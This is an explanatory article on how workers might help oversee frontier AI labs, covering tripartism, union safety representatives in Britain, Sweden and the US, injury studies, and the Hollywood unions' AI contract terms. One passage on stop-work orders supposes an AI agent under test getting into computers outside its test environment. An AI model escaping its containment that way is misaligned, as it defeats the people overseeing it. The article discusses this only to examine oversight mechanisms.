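# Worker voice in governing AI firms: unions, codetermination and employee organizing

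## What does it mean for workers to help oversee an AI firm?

Worker oversight of an AI company means that the people who do the company's work help check how it behaves, alongside its managers, investors and regulators. Most of the methods long predate language models, including unions, elected safety representatives, seats on company boards and walkouts. Some workers now want a say in how a company builds, tests and sells AI systems, as well as in pay and working hours.

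The companies at issue are frontier developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the term "frontier developer" and applies to entities that "trained or initiated the training" of models that need very large amounts of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

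These companies have written many of their safety commitments themselves. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to the bill summary carried by the news organization CalMatters. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill from the 2024 session, and a State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

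Federal policy leaves even more to the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In December the six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Outside auditors are a real addition, but the companies hire them, and no law requires the companies to keep their promise to do so.

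### Tripartism: adding a third party

The best-developed argument for involving workers in oversight comes from the theory of business regulation and is decades older than the AI labs. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) started from the problem that repeated dealings between the same inspectors and the same firm make cooperation easier, but also collusion. Both sides have a reason to behave well because each can retaliate next time if the other doesn't. The inspector can overlook a technical breach, and the firm can fix the real hazard instead of following the rulebook to the letter. But the firm also has time to learn which officials will take bribes. Even without bribes, officials may gradually come to see things as the firm does, which scholars of regulation call "capture".

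Some evidence for this came from an earlier study of ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. Agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when they sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and when many of those inspectors came from the industry. This pattern is consistent with both healthy cooperation and capture. Frontier AI would fit it fairly well, because there are only a handful of companies and much of the expertise is inside them.

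Ayres and Braithwaite worked through the problem with a small game from John Scholz, another scholar of regulation. A factory can comply with a pollution law in good faith or evade it, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce the rules strictly. Each cell below gives the sulfur removed from the air in a year and the cost to the firm.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator goes by the book |
|---|---|---|
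| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the regulator and the firm deal with each other only once, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. They get 75 tons for $3 million, when cooperating would have given them 100 tons for $2 million. Repeated dealings can lead them to cooperate, provided that the regulator is strict when the firm evades the rules and relents when it complies again.

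Capture removes the strictness. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote the captured regulator's payoff as a weighted average:

(1 − α) × the regulator's original payoff + α × the firm's payoff

Here α is 0 for a regulator whom nobody has captured and 1 for a regulator who wants only what the firm wants. As α rises, evasion bothers the regulator less, until punishing it no longer seems worthwhile. If payoffs are evenly spaced, as in the table, and both sides' payoffs are on a common scale, the regulator stops punishing evasion once α exceeds 1/3, which is when the firm's interest counts for more than half as much as the public's. A little sympathy is still useful, because an official who cares about the firm's costs has less reason to punish a firm that is cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep this kind of capture while preventing the kind that lets evasion go unpunished.

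The usual precautions are to rotate inspectors and to narrow their discretion. Both get in the way of the cooperation that made the relationship worth having. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed instead to leave the relationship alone and add a third player, a scheme they called tripartism. A public interest group would get:

- access to all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
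- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

The rights depend on each other. A group without the information cannot tell an honest firm from a cheating one, so its safest course is to attack every time, which ruins cooperation for everyone. Standing to sue gives the regulator and the firm a reason to listen to the group, and Ayres and Braithwaite expected a group with a seat at the table to treat court as a last resort. The third player also makes capture more expensive. If winning over the regulator or any one group costs L, a firm that faces N groups has to spend (N + 1) × L for the same benefit, and it wastes the money if a single group holds out. A firm can capture a group's leaders too, but rivals inside or outside the group can see what the leaders agreed to and compete to replace them.

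Workplace safety was the simplest setting Ayres and Braithwaite could find for tripartism, with the union as the third player alongside the regulator and the firm. The union's elected safety representatives would accompany the inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting, receive the report, and pursue enforcement themselves if the inspector wrongly declined to. By 1992 most Australian states had moved roughly this way. Unions suit the job because their members work next to the hazard every day, while an inspector only visits, and because a union can supply technical and legal help. Workers without a union could also elect a representative, but Ayres and Braithwaite wondered where that person would turn for advice. They wrote that tripartism will not work without a base of power and information.

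Ayres and Braithwaite offered the scheme as a theory for others to test, and some of the evidence they cited goes against it. Scholz compared thirty-four US states and found that safety enforcement was less effective where labor was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that poor enforcement might have prompted workers to complain, rather than the reverse. They also pointed out that Scholz had measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is very different from taking part in decisions. Other studies persuaded them that weak or apathetic worker groups were a bigger problem than overzealous ones.

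A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that they did not take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough. Their own book describes how Australian car unions joined manufacturers in securing high tariffs at the expense of car buyers. A union that is a sound check on a firm's machinery can still side with the firm against its customers.

Applying tripartism to AI raises a more basic difficulty, because it requires a regulator and a statute, and a voluntary accord creates no offense to prosecute. Ayres and Braithwaite also designed it to enforce rules that a legislature had already settled, whereas much of the dispute over frontier AI is about what the rules should be. In a factory, the people who know about a hazard are largely the people it would injure, but lab staff may know about a danger that would fall mostly on strangers, so their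 knowledge doesn't settle whether they represent the public.

### Four groups under one name

In arguments about AI, "labor" can refer to any of four groups. Lab employees are the researchers, engineers and other staff on the developer's own payroll. They are well paid, often partly in shares, and some see a model long before the public does. Data workers label data, rate model answers or moderate content. Like many other contractors, they often work for an outsourcing firm, so the lab may not legally be their employer.

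A far larger group is workers whose jobs AI changes, from actors to call-center staff. Most have no contract with a developer and can bargain only with their own employers. Union federations, such as the AFL-CIO in the United States, lobby for working people in general and usually leave contract negotiations to their member unions.

Suppose that a lab's safety team asks for a three-month delay to a model that can handle customer calls. Researchers who distrust the model will want the delay, while colleagues who hope to sell shares soon may not. Contractors who test the model might get three more months of work. For call-center staff, the delay only postpones the threat, since a safe model would replace them just as well. A union federation might represent those call-center workers as well as electricians who build data centers and want the whole industry to speed up. If a government then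 reserved a seat for "labor" on an AI oversight body, the positions taken from that seat would depend largely on which of these people held it.

### Exit, voice and the channels open to workers

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for what people can do when an organization goes wrong. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to try voice first.

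How much workers achieve by leaving in protest depends on who they are. A prominent researcher who resigns may embarrass the lab and strengthen a competitor, while a contractor who rates answers is easy to replace. Both lose the access that informed their objections.

Voice also takes time and effort. Even where nobody retaliates, one employee who complains may spend more of both than any likely gain would justify. A group can share the work, which is part of the case for unions. *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff*, a statistical study of unions and job-leaving, found that unionized workers quit less, even after adjusting for unions' monopoly power and the selection of workers into unions. Voice seems to account for some of the difference, though according to the study it is very hard to separate from everything else a union does.

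*Hirschman and Voice* urges caution in applying these terms to the workplace. It is reasonable to assume that firms will generally try to respond when customers' preferences change, but scholars of employment disagree about whether employers and employees can have that kind of relationship, and the balance of power between them needs closer attention. An employer may ignore or punish employees who speak up, so it matters a great deal whether they have the backing of a law or contract.

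A union is an organization of workers that represents them in dealings with employers. It does this mainly through collective bargaining, in which it negotiates a binding contract with the employer for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. Bargaining normally starts only after recognition, when the employer accepts the union as the bargaining partner for that group, either voluntarily or under legal compulsion. A works council is a separate body with its own legal rights, elected by all employees of a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. Germany combines works councils with employee seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors a company's executives. Such rights to share in company decisions are called codetermination.

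The strength of these rights varies. A right to information only requires the employer to tell workers something. A right to consultation also requires it to hear their views, but it can then do as it likes. If workers have a veto, the employer cannot go ahead unless they agree. Some channels give workers none of these rights and only protect the person who speaks. For example, SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell a regulator or their employer about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

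| Channel | Who holds the right | What it gives | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety representative | A worker whom a union appoints or colleagues elect | Information and consultation; in some places, power to stop dangerous work | Safety inspectors and courts |
| Collective bargaining | A recognized union | Information and negotiation; a veto over changes to terms the contract has fixed | In the US, the National Labor Relations Board, arbitrators and courts |
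| Works council (Germany) | A body that all employees elect | Information and consultation; a veto on certain listed matters | Labor courts and conciliation panels |
| Board seats (Germany) | Employee members of the supervisory board | Information and a vote, but normally no veto | Courts |
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53) | Individual employees | Protection when reporting a danger | Courts |
| Protest and open letters | Any group of employees | No say; in the US, some protection against reprisals | In the US, the National Labor Relations Board, if the protest concerns working conditions |

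The stronger rights in the table mostly concern employees' own conditions. In the United States, an employer must bargain with a recognized union over wages, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. It can generally refuse to bargain over which products to sell, and a lab would probably put the release of a model in that category.

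## Do union safety representatives make workplaces safer, and could AI labs have them?

A safety representative is a worker who checks a workplace on colleagues' behalf and raises hazards with the employer. Representatives have regular access to the work and a right to see the records, both of which outside overseers of AI mostly lack. National rules differ most on what representatives can do when the employer disagrees. A British representative can inspect and object, and a Swedish one can also halt the work. American workers have the narrower right to send someone along when a government inspector visits.

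### Britain: inspection and information

Britain's *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* let any union that the employer recognizes appoint safety representatives from among the employees, preferably people with two years in the job or in similar work. The representatives' powers begin once the union has sent the employer their names in writing.

Union safety representatives can inspect the workplace every three months, after giving reasonable written notice. They can inspect sooner if working conditions have changed substantially, or if the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has published new information about a hazard there. They can also inspect after a serious accident. Managers may be present, but the employer has to let representatives talk to staff privately.

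Representatives can read and copy the documents that safety law requires the employer to keep, apart from individuals' health records. The employer must also give them any other information it has that they need for their role. The exceptions are for national security, personal information, material gathered for a lawsuit, and anything whose disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to the business for reasons other than its effect on health, safety or welfare.

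Since 1993 employers have had to consult representatives "in good time" about the safety consequences of new technology, including while planning it. Representatives are entitled to paid time for their work and training, and can go to a tribunal if the employer refuses the time or the pay. If two of them ask in writing for a safety committee, the employer has three months to set one up.

Safety representatives cannot give the employer orders, but they can take an unresolved matter to a government inspector, who does have that power. The scheme applies only where a union is recognized. Elsewhere, regulations from 1996 require the employer to consult staff directly or through elected representatives, but those representatives have no right to inspect. At Google DeepMind in London, where staff are seeking a union ballot, recognition would let the union appoint representatives with the full 1977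 powers.

The regulations make one exception that could suit a scattered workforce. They let the actors' union Equity and the Musicians' Union appoint representatives who don't work for the employer, presumably because performers change jobs so often.

### Sweden: the power to stop work

*The Swedish Work Environment Act* requires a safety representative wherever five or more people regularly work. The local union that has a collective agreement with the employer appoints the representative. If there is no such union, the employees appoint one, who has the same full legal powers. Representatives take part in planning new equipment, premises and working methods, and can see the documents they need. The employer may not hinder them or give them worse conditions because of the role, and must pay compensation if it does.

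A representative who wants something fixed first asks the employer, who must immediately confirm the request in writing and answer without delay. If the employer doesn't, the representative can go to the Swedish Work Environment Authority, which must then consider issuing an order or a ban. The authority tells representatives in *Request for action on working conditions and working hours* that contacting the employer is normally enough.

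Some dangers can't wait for an exchange of letters. If work poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health, and the employer won't put it right at once, the representative can suspend it. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* gives the steps:

1. The representative tells the employer that the work must stop and why, and keeps a written record.
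2. If the employer agrees about the danger, it fixes the problem, and work resumes once the representative agrees that it is safe. Nobody needs to call the authority.
3. If the employer disagrees, it calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next. Sometimes it decides by telephone.
4. The authority either bans the work or lets it resume, and each side has three weeks to appeal to a court.

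The representative is not liable for any loss that the stoppage causes. This would be a lot of power for one employee if a stoppage could last for months, but the quick ruling limits the loss from a mistaken stoppage. The right covers danger to employees and hired workers, but not to customers or the public.

Small workplaces can have a safety representative from outside. If a workplace has no safety committee, a local union branch with at least one member there may appoint a regional safety representative. In the 2019/20 session the government tried to give these representatives access to more workplaces, but Parliament's labor market committee opposed the bill in *Utvidgad tillträdesrätt för de regionala skyddsombuden* and asked for an inquiry into what the representatives achieve. The Act still requires the branch to have a member at the workplace.

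### The United States: walking with the inspector

When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects a US workplace, federal law lets an employee representative accompany the inspector on the tour of the site, known as the walkaround. Most US workers have nothing like the British right to make their own inspections.

The long dispute is over whether the employees' representative can be an outsider, such as a union official at a workplace that has no union. OSHA had a policy that allowed this, but a business federation sued and the first Trump administration dropped it, as the law firm Haynes Boone recounted in *OSHA's Union Walk Around Rule Rescinded by OSHA*. In 2024, OSHA issued a formal rule, *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process*, which allows a third party to accompany the inspector if the inspector sees good cause to think they are reasonably necessary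 to an effective inspection.

Business groups sued again before the rule took effect at the end of May 2024. In *Chamber v. OSHA* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the rule opens worksites to union organizers, activists, plaintiffs' lawyers "and even competitors". According to *Walk Like a CSHO* (2026), the challenge was still active in February 2026, and the law firm Sidley had seen "little to no use" of the revised rule by federal inspectors. Manufacturers have asked the current Trump administration to rescind the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection Suit*.

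A July 2026 ruling may hurt OSHA's case. The federal appeals court that covers Texas, where the business groups sued, struck down a separate OSHA requirement that employers record work-related mental illnesses. The court held that section 8 of the safety statute didn't authorize the requirement, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026). The walkaround right also comes from section 8, though Congress wrote that right into the text.

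California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, runs its own safety agency, Cal/OSHA. State law already provides for a walkaround. In February 2026 the agency proposed a rule under which the employees' representative could be a colleague, a union or a third party, and in July it released a revised draft for comment. The labs are nonunion, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) expects the biggest change in nonunion workplaces, where employees' representatives have rarely taken part in walkarounds.

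### The record on injuries and enforcement

The best-known British study, *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), used a 1990 survey to compare injury rates across manufacturing plants with different safety arrangements. Employers with union health and safety committees had half the injury rate of those that managed safety without unions or joint arrangements, according to a summary by the TUC, Britain's union federation, which has an obvious interest in the result. A bigger concern is that a survey from a single year can't separate the effect of a committee from other differences between plants. Managers who take safety seriously, for example, may both welcome a committee and have fewer accidents regardless of it.

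Simple comparisons of union and non-union workplaces can also understate what unions achieve, if unions tend to organize the more dangerous ones. Hazards, a British campaigning magazine, quotes a London School of Economics analysis which found that "unions gravitate towards accident prone workplaces and react by reducing injury rates". The analysis estimated that the injury rate was 24 percent lower where a union was present.

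Neither result separates the effect of safety representatives from the other effects of unions. *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain* cites Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who in 1897 described unions lobbying for safety laws and raising the pay for dangerous jobs. Higher pay for dangerous work gives employers a reason to remove the danger. A union plant could be safer for those reasons even if its safety representative did very little.

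American researchers have looked more closely at enforcement. In *Enforcing OSHA* (1991), the economist David Weil compared union and nonunion manufacturing plants and found that OSHA inspected the union plants more often and more thoroughly, and fined them more for violations. He attributed this to unions helping workers use rights that the law gives everyone. Nonunion employees can also ask for an inspection or accompany the inspector, but they have to know they have the right and be willing to risk displeasing their boss. However, union plants tend to be larger and older, which may explain some of the extra attention.

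In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (2022), Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang dealt with this problem by comparing workplaces where a union had barely won a representation election with workplaces where it had barely lost. A plant where 51 percent voted for the union is probably similar to one where 49 percent did, so a later difference between the two groups is likely due to the union. After narrow wins, OSHA inspected more often, workers' representatives accompanied more of the inspections, and the agency cited more violations and imposed larger penalties.

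This is the strongest evidence that a union changes how safety law works in practice. But a union that wins an election by three votes may be weaker than one that wins easily, and the result is about enforcement, which can increase without making anyone safer.

The most useful evidence on injuries and deaths comes from coal mining. Alison Morantz, a legal scholar at Stanford, noted in *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) that earlier research had found no sign that unionization reduced either in US mines during the 1970s and 1980s. Morantz used better data to examine underground mines from 1993 to 2010. Unionization was associated with very roughly 15 to 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 30 to 80 percent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide partly because deaths are rare. Union and nonunion mines also differ in size, age and geology, and statistical adjustment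 may not fully account for those differences.

The results for deaths fit with other work. Donado summarized 25 studies of unions and occupational injuries in a dissertation and found that most associated unions with fewer fatal injuries.

### Why recorded injuries can rise

Morantz also found that union mines reported more injuries in total, though fewer severe ones. In Britain, Hazards cites a Cambridge study from 2000 in which workplaces with a larger share of union members had higher rates of injury and illness. Taken at face value, these higher figures suggest that unions make work more dangerous.

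Reporting explains at least part of this. A worker with a strained back may say nothing for fear of losing shifts, and a supervisor may prefer not to record the injury. A union makes reporting safer and may insist that injuries be recorded. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records 40. After its workers unionize, injuries fall to 80 but the factory records 60. Injuries have fallen by a fifth while the official figure has risen by half. Deaths and amputations are much harder to leave out, which is why Morantz trusted those figures more.

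Unions tend to organize dangerous workplaces, and this selection would produce the same pattern. Some of the increase could also be a real effect of unions. They may accept more risk in return for higher pay, and scholars have suggested that seniority rules in union mines encourage miners to bid for jobs they have little experience in.

An AI lab would have the same problem. If it appointed safety representatives and its logged incidents doubled, that might only mean that staff were reporting more near misses. A better test would be to count events that are hard to hide, such as a breach that another company discovers.

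### How soon someone finds a hazard

Representatives' main advantage over inspectors is that they are there more often. Suppose that a hazard appears at a random moment and stays until someone notices it. If inspections come at a regular interval T, and each has an independent probability p of catching the hazard, then the average delay is:

T × (1/p − 1/2)

On average, the first inspection comes half an inspection interval after a hazard appears, and each inspection that misses the hazard delays its discovery by another full interval. The figures below assume that an official inspector comes every ten years and catches 90 percent of hazards, while worker representatives of varying skill inspect every quarter.

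| Who inspects | How often | Chance of catching the hazard each time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official inspector | Every 10 years | 90% | 6.1 years |
| Worker representative | Every 3 months | 50% | 4.5 months |
| Worker representative | Every 3 months | 10% | 2.4 years |
| Worker representative | Every 3 months | 4% | 6.1 years |

On these numbers, a representative could miss 96 percent of hazards on each round and still do as well as the expert. But this assumes that each round is an independent chance to spot a hazard, which makes the representative look better than they are. Someone who overlooks a loose guard rail in March may spot it in June, but someone who has never heard of a particular toxic gas will miss it every time. Official inspectors have that sort of knowledge, and they usually find problems. In one Swedish campaign, they demanded changes at 90 percent of the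 workplaces they inspected, according to a report for SLIC, a committee of European labor inspectors.

Inspection frequency can't fully explain the coal results either, because US law already requires at least four full government inspections of every underground mine each year. If union mines really are safer, their representatives must be adding something to these inspections, perhaps by noticing hazards between visits or telling inspectors where to look.

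### What a lab representative would do

Much of the existing law would already apply to an AI lab because a lab is a workplace. Representatives could inspect the electrical equipment in a data center, raise concerns about exhaustion before a product launch, or ask what support the company gives to people who spend their days reading violent material. Danger from the models themselves would need a different kind of inspection, mostly of records.

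Suppose a lab's published safety framework promises to test every new model for help with making biological weapons. A representative could check whether the team tested the version that went on sale or an earlier one, what it scored, and whether anyone changed the pass mark afterwards. They could also talk to the testers without a manager in the room. Most of the hazards they found this way would be broken procedures, which a colleague with the right access can recognize without being the company's best scientist. More frequent inspections wouldn't reveal a danger that nobody at the lab understands, just as they wouldn't reveal the unknown gas.

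The inspection timetable would also have to change. A lab can finish and release a new version of a model in less than three months, so a representative who inspected quarterly could miss it entirely. It would make more sense to tie inspections to events, such as a major training run, a rollout to the company's own staff or a public release. British rules already allow an extra inspection after a substantial change in working conditions.

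To do the job, a representative would need:

- the full test results, as well as the summary that the company publishes;
- the log of incidents and near misses, including those involving models that only staff use;
- a record of each exception to the safety framework, with the name of the person who approved it.

In Britain, safety representatives have a right to copy only the documents that safety law requires an employer to keep. A similar right at AI labs would be of little use until a statute required labs to keep specific records.

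### What a stop-work order would halt

Some events at a lab would meet Sweden's standard of an immediate and serious danger. For example, if an AI agent being tested had got into computers outside its test environment, a representative could order the team to shut down that run. A mistaken order would usually do little harm, because engineers could restart the run.

Other cases fit less well. A training run that might produce a dangerous model in two months poses a serious danger, but perhaps not an immediate one. The public release of a model that has failed a test fits better. If the company plans to let people download the model, the order has to come before the release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Halting a running service carries its own risks if, for example, hospitals depend on it.

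The Swedish request procedure may be more useful than the stop-work order for dangers that develop slowly, and it leaves a record even when the request fails. The representative asks in writing for, say, another round of tests. The lab has to answer promptly, and if it doesn't, the regulator must look into the matter.

Either procedure needs a regulator that can rule on the dispute, within a day or so for a stop-work order. A workplace inspector can judge a scaffold that quickly, but judging a frontier model would take specialists who already had access to it. Neither California's SB 53 nor the White House accord provides a regulator with such specialists. A union and a lab could instead agree by contract to keep an outside arbitrator on call, which would be quicker to set up than a new agency but would require the lab's consent.

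### Secrecy

Labs guard their training methods closely and would have good grounds to resist giving an outsider free access to their workplaces. Safety law already makes allowances for this. Cal/OSHA's *Notice of Proposed Modifications to California Code of Regulations* (2026), the July draft of the walkaround rule, would let an employer require that the employees' representative in an area containing trade secrets be someone who works there or whom the employer has authorized to enter. If there is no such person, the inspector would have to consult a reasonable number of the people who work in the area.

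In a factory this might close off one room, but a lab could plausibly say that its whole research floor contains trade secrets, and so keep out any union expert it didn't like. It couldn't use the clause against a representative who already works there. The British exception for "substantial injury" to the business would cause more trouble, since a lab might argue that it covers almost any unpublished result. A representative could answer that the exception doesn't apply when the injury comes from what the result reveals about safety. But the regulations concern safety at work, so the lab would probably reply that they don't cover risks to the public.

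An employee with the same access as colleagues, and the same duty to protect trade secrets, therefore seems the most workable choice. They would need permission to tell the regulator everything and to give their colleagues at least a bare conclusion, such as "the company skipped a test that it had promised". They would also need someone to advise them. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that elected representatives without a union behind them would lack such help, and the problem is worse when the subject is secret and technical. A union or public body could employ a few experts with clearance to see material from several labs, rather like Sweden's regional representatives. The labs would object to sharing these experts with their competitors.

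Safety representatives' pay and status need protection too. Sweden guarantees that representatives will not have worse conditions because of the role. At an AI lab, that guarantee would have to cover share awards and access to computing power, because losing either would penalize a researcher even on full salary.

Data workers raise a different problem, because many work for outsourcing firms. The Swedish Act partly addresses this by requiring a company that controls a site to let in the representatives of other firms' employees who work there. Site access wouldn't help people who rate model answers from home, so a version of this rule for data workers would need to give representatives access to the lab's instructions and complaint records instead. Representatives from outside the employer, like those British actors and musicians have, might also suit people who move between short contracts.

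### Danger to other people

A press operator who reports a broken safety guard is protecting their own hands, so they have a strong reason to keep checking for hazards, and they soon learn if a repair didn't work. Staff at AI labs mostly lack this motive and feedback, because the harm from a released model would fall largely on people outside the lab.

The law has the same gap. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, the statute behind the 1977 regulations, requires employers to protect people outside their workforce, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks the business creates. But the representatives speak for employees, and employers must consult them about employees' safety. They may investigate "potential hazards" at the workplace, and a union could try to argue that this includes a dangerous model, though the argument would be novel. Sweden's stop-work right plainly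 wouldn't apply unless the model endangered someone working in the workplace.

A nuclear site is a closer parallel to an AI lab than a factory is. The British regulations cover nuclear sites, where an accident could harm people many miles away, and safety representatives there receive information from the nuclear inspectors. But workers at a reactor are likely to be among the first casualties, so by protecting themselves they also protect the neighbors. The same is true of some dangers at a lab, such as an agent that attacks the company's own systems, but not of a model that works exactly as the company intended and helps a customer hurt someone.

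A legislature could close the legal gap by making danger to the public part of the representative's job, with a right to report it to a regulator. It would be harder to give representatives the motive to do that job. The studies don't show how well they would do it without that motive, because the injuries and deaths counted were the workers' own.

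## What did the Hollywood unions win on AI?

A union can negotiate rules on AI with employers without waiting for legislation. The rules go into a contract, which an arbitrator (a private judge whom both sides accept) can enforce. The best-known examples come from American film and television, where two unions bargain separately with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios and streaming services. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers.

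The Hollywood writers' and actors' unions both struck in 2023, partly over AI. The writers walked out on May 2 and reached a tentative deal on September 24, the strike's 146th day, according to the dates in Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The actors struck for 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023). In 2026 both unions renewed their contracts without a strike.

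| Contract | Strike before the deal | Vote in favor | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA, 2023 | 146 days | 99% | May 1, 2026 |
| SAG-AFTRA, 2023 | 118 days | 78% | June 30, 2026 |
| WGA, 2026 | None | 90% | May 1, 2030 |
| SAG-AFTRA, 2026 | None | 91% | June 30, 2030 |

WGA (2026) announced in April that the writers had voted 4,282 to 456. Turnout among the actors was about 19 percent, according to Martin Cid Magazine, so their 91 percent vote is weak evidence of what the members who didn't vote thought.

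### The writers' terms

The writers' contract covers "literary material", its term for scripts, outlines and similar work. In 2023 the guild added an article on generative AI, which the summary by WGA (2023) reduces to four rules:

- AI can't write or rewrite literary material, and its output isn't "source material", the term for something like a novel that a writer adapts.
- A writer may use AI if the company consents and the writer follows its policies, but the company can't require it.
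- The company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI or contains AI-generated text.
- The guild reserves the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or some other law.

The first rule mostly protects writers' pay and credit. Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with a chatbot and hires a writer to fix it. Without the rule, the studio could treat the job as a rewrite, which generally pays less than a first draft, and the writer might have to share the credit. Under the 2023 rule, the studio must treat the writer as the screenplay's first, according to WGA's *Know Your Rights*. A writer explaining the terms to LAist said AI output "does not stand on its own", unlike a book that someone adapts.

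Credit can make a large difference to a writer's residuals, which are payments for reuse of their work. Under the 2026 contract, the formula for an hour-long drama on a big streaming service starts from $30,398 for the story and script together, but $21,058 for the script alone (WGA, 2026). If a chatbot's outline could count as the story, a studio might cut the writer's starting amount by almost a third.

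The third rule makes the first easier to enforce, because a writer who doesn't know that a draft came from a machine can't claim to be its first human author. But it depends on the studio's honesty, which a writer may have no easy way to check.

The 2023 contract also requires each company to meet with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss the company's current and planned use of generative AI. The guild has since met with every major studio individually, according to its magazine, Written By. At these meetings the guild can learn about a company's plans and give its views, but it can't veto them. The meetings also take place under confidentiality agreements, so the guild's negotiators may learn of a plan that they can't describe to the writers it would affect.

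### Replicas and synthetic performers

The actors' contracts distinguish between two uses of AI. A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real performer. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character who isn't recognizable as anyone. A studio that wants a replica can ask the performer it copies, but a synthetic performer has no such person to ask, so the 2023 contract requires the studio to go to the union instead.

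Suppose that a studio wants to scan an actor who plays a pilot, and use the scan for scenes that the actor never films. Under the 2023 terms, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The studio gives the actor 48 hours' notice of the scan.
2. The actor consents in a separate document or in a clause of the employment contract that they sign or initial separately.
3. The studio pays for the time. A scan on a day when the actor isn't otherwise working usually earns a day's pay.
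4. Before using the replica, the studio needs consent to a reasonably specific description of what it will do, unless the scene stays substantially as scripted and performed.
5. The studio estimates how many days the actor would have needed to perform the new scenes in person, and pays for those days. If the answer is three days at $1,500 a day, the actor gets $4,500.

The studio generally has to ask for consent again before using a performer's digital replica in a different film, and negotiate a price no lower than the union's daily minimum. Consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. If a dead performer's consent is needed and nobody can find an authorized representative, the union can give it.

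The consent requirement protects some actors more than others. A star can strike out a replica clause, but a newcomer who finds one in a first contract may reasonably think the job depends on signing it. The pay rule also has a weakness, because the producer who saves money by using the replica also estimates how many days of work it replaced. The contract requires a good-faith estimate based on objective criteria, which at least gives the union a basis for challenging it.

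The 2023 terms for synthetic performers were much weaker. A studio that used one in a human role, in place of an actor it would have hired under the contract, had to notify SAG-AFTRA and give the union a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any", so the talks could end with no payment. The union could take a violation to arbitration, but could seek only money.

One rule required producers to get a real actor's consent if they typed the actor's name and a facial feature, such as the nose, into an AI system and the result had that actor's recognizable feature.

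### What changed in 2026

The writers kept their 2023 terms and added a paragraph on training data. A company that licenses writers' work for AI training must now notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, "meet to discuss" the license, "including remuneration, if any". This is narrower than a duty to bargain, and it guarantees writers no share of the money. The paragraph also sets no deadline for the notice, so the guild might hear about a license after the company has signed it.

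The duty applies only if:

- the company grants the license to a business outside its own corporate group;
- that business pays for it;
- the AI system is commercially available and open to the public;
- the purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

The first condition leaves a large gap. The contract's list of companies includes Amazon Studios and Apple Development, which belong to groups that build AI models. If Amazon Studios let another part of Amazon train a model on its scripts, the new paragraph wouldn't require it to notify the guild. The paragraph also wouldn't cover a studio that trained a private model for its own use. The guild could still ask about either at a twice-yearly meeting, and the contract preserves the guild's right under labor law to request information it needs to enforce the AI article.

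AI also competed with other demands. The guild's health fund was short of money, and the WGA summary describes it as a key focus of the talks. The deal should bring the fund at least an extra $321 million over four years, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. Because a union negotiates its demands as a package, members worried about their health insurance have good reason to accept a modest AI clause.

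SAG-AFTRA won more changes, several of which close gaps in its 2023 deal. The most detailed account of the new terms is the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, so the new contract gives those replicas the same protection as scanned ones. A studio can no longer justify altering an actor's performance by pointing to a script that the actor hadn't received by the last day of filming the scene. If a studio uses a replica that someone else made, it must pay at least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them. For films and shows that begin shooting from July 2027, studios will also need an actor's consent to dub them into another language with a replica. The 2023 contract didn't require that consent.

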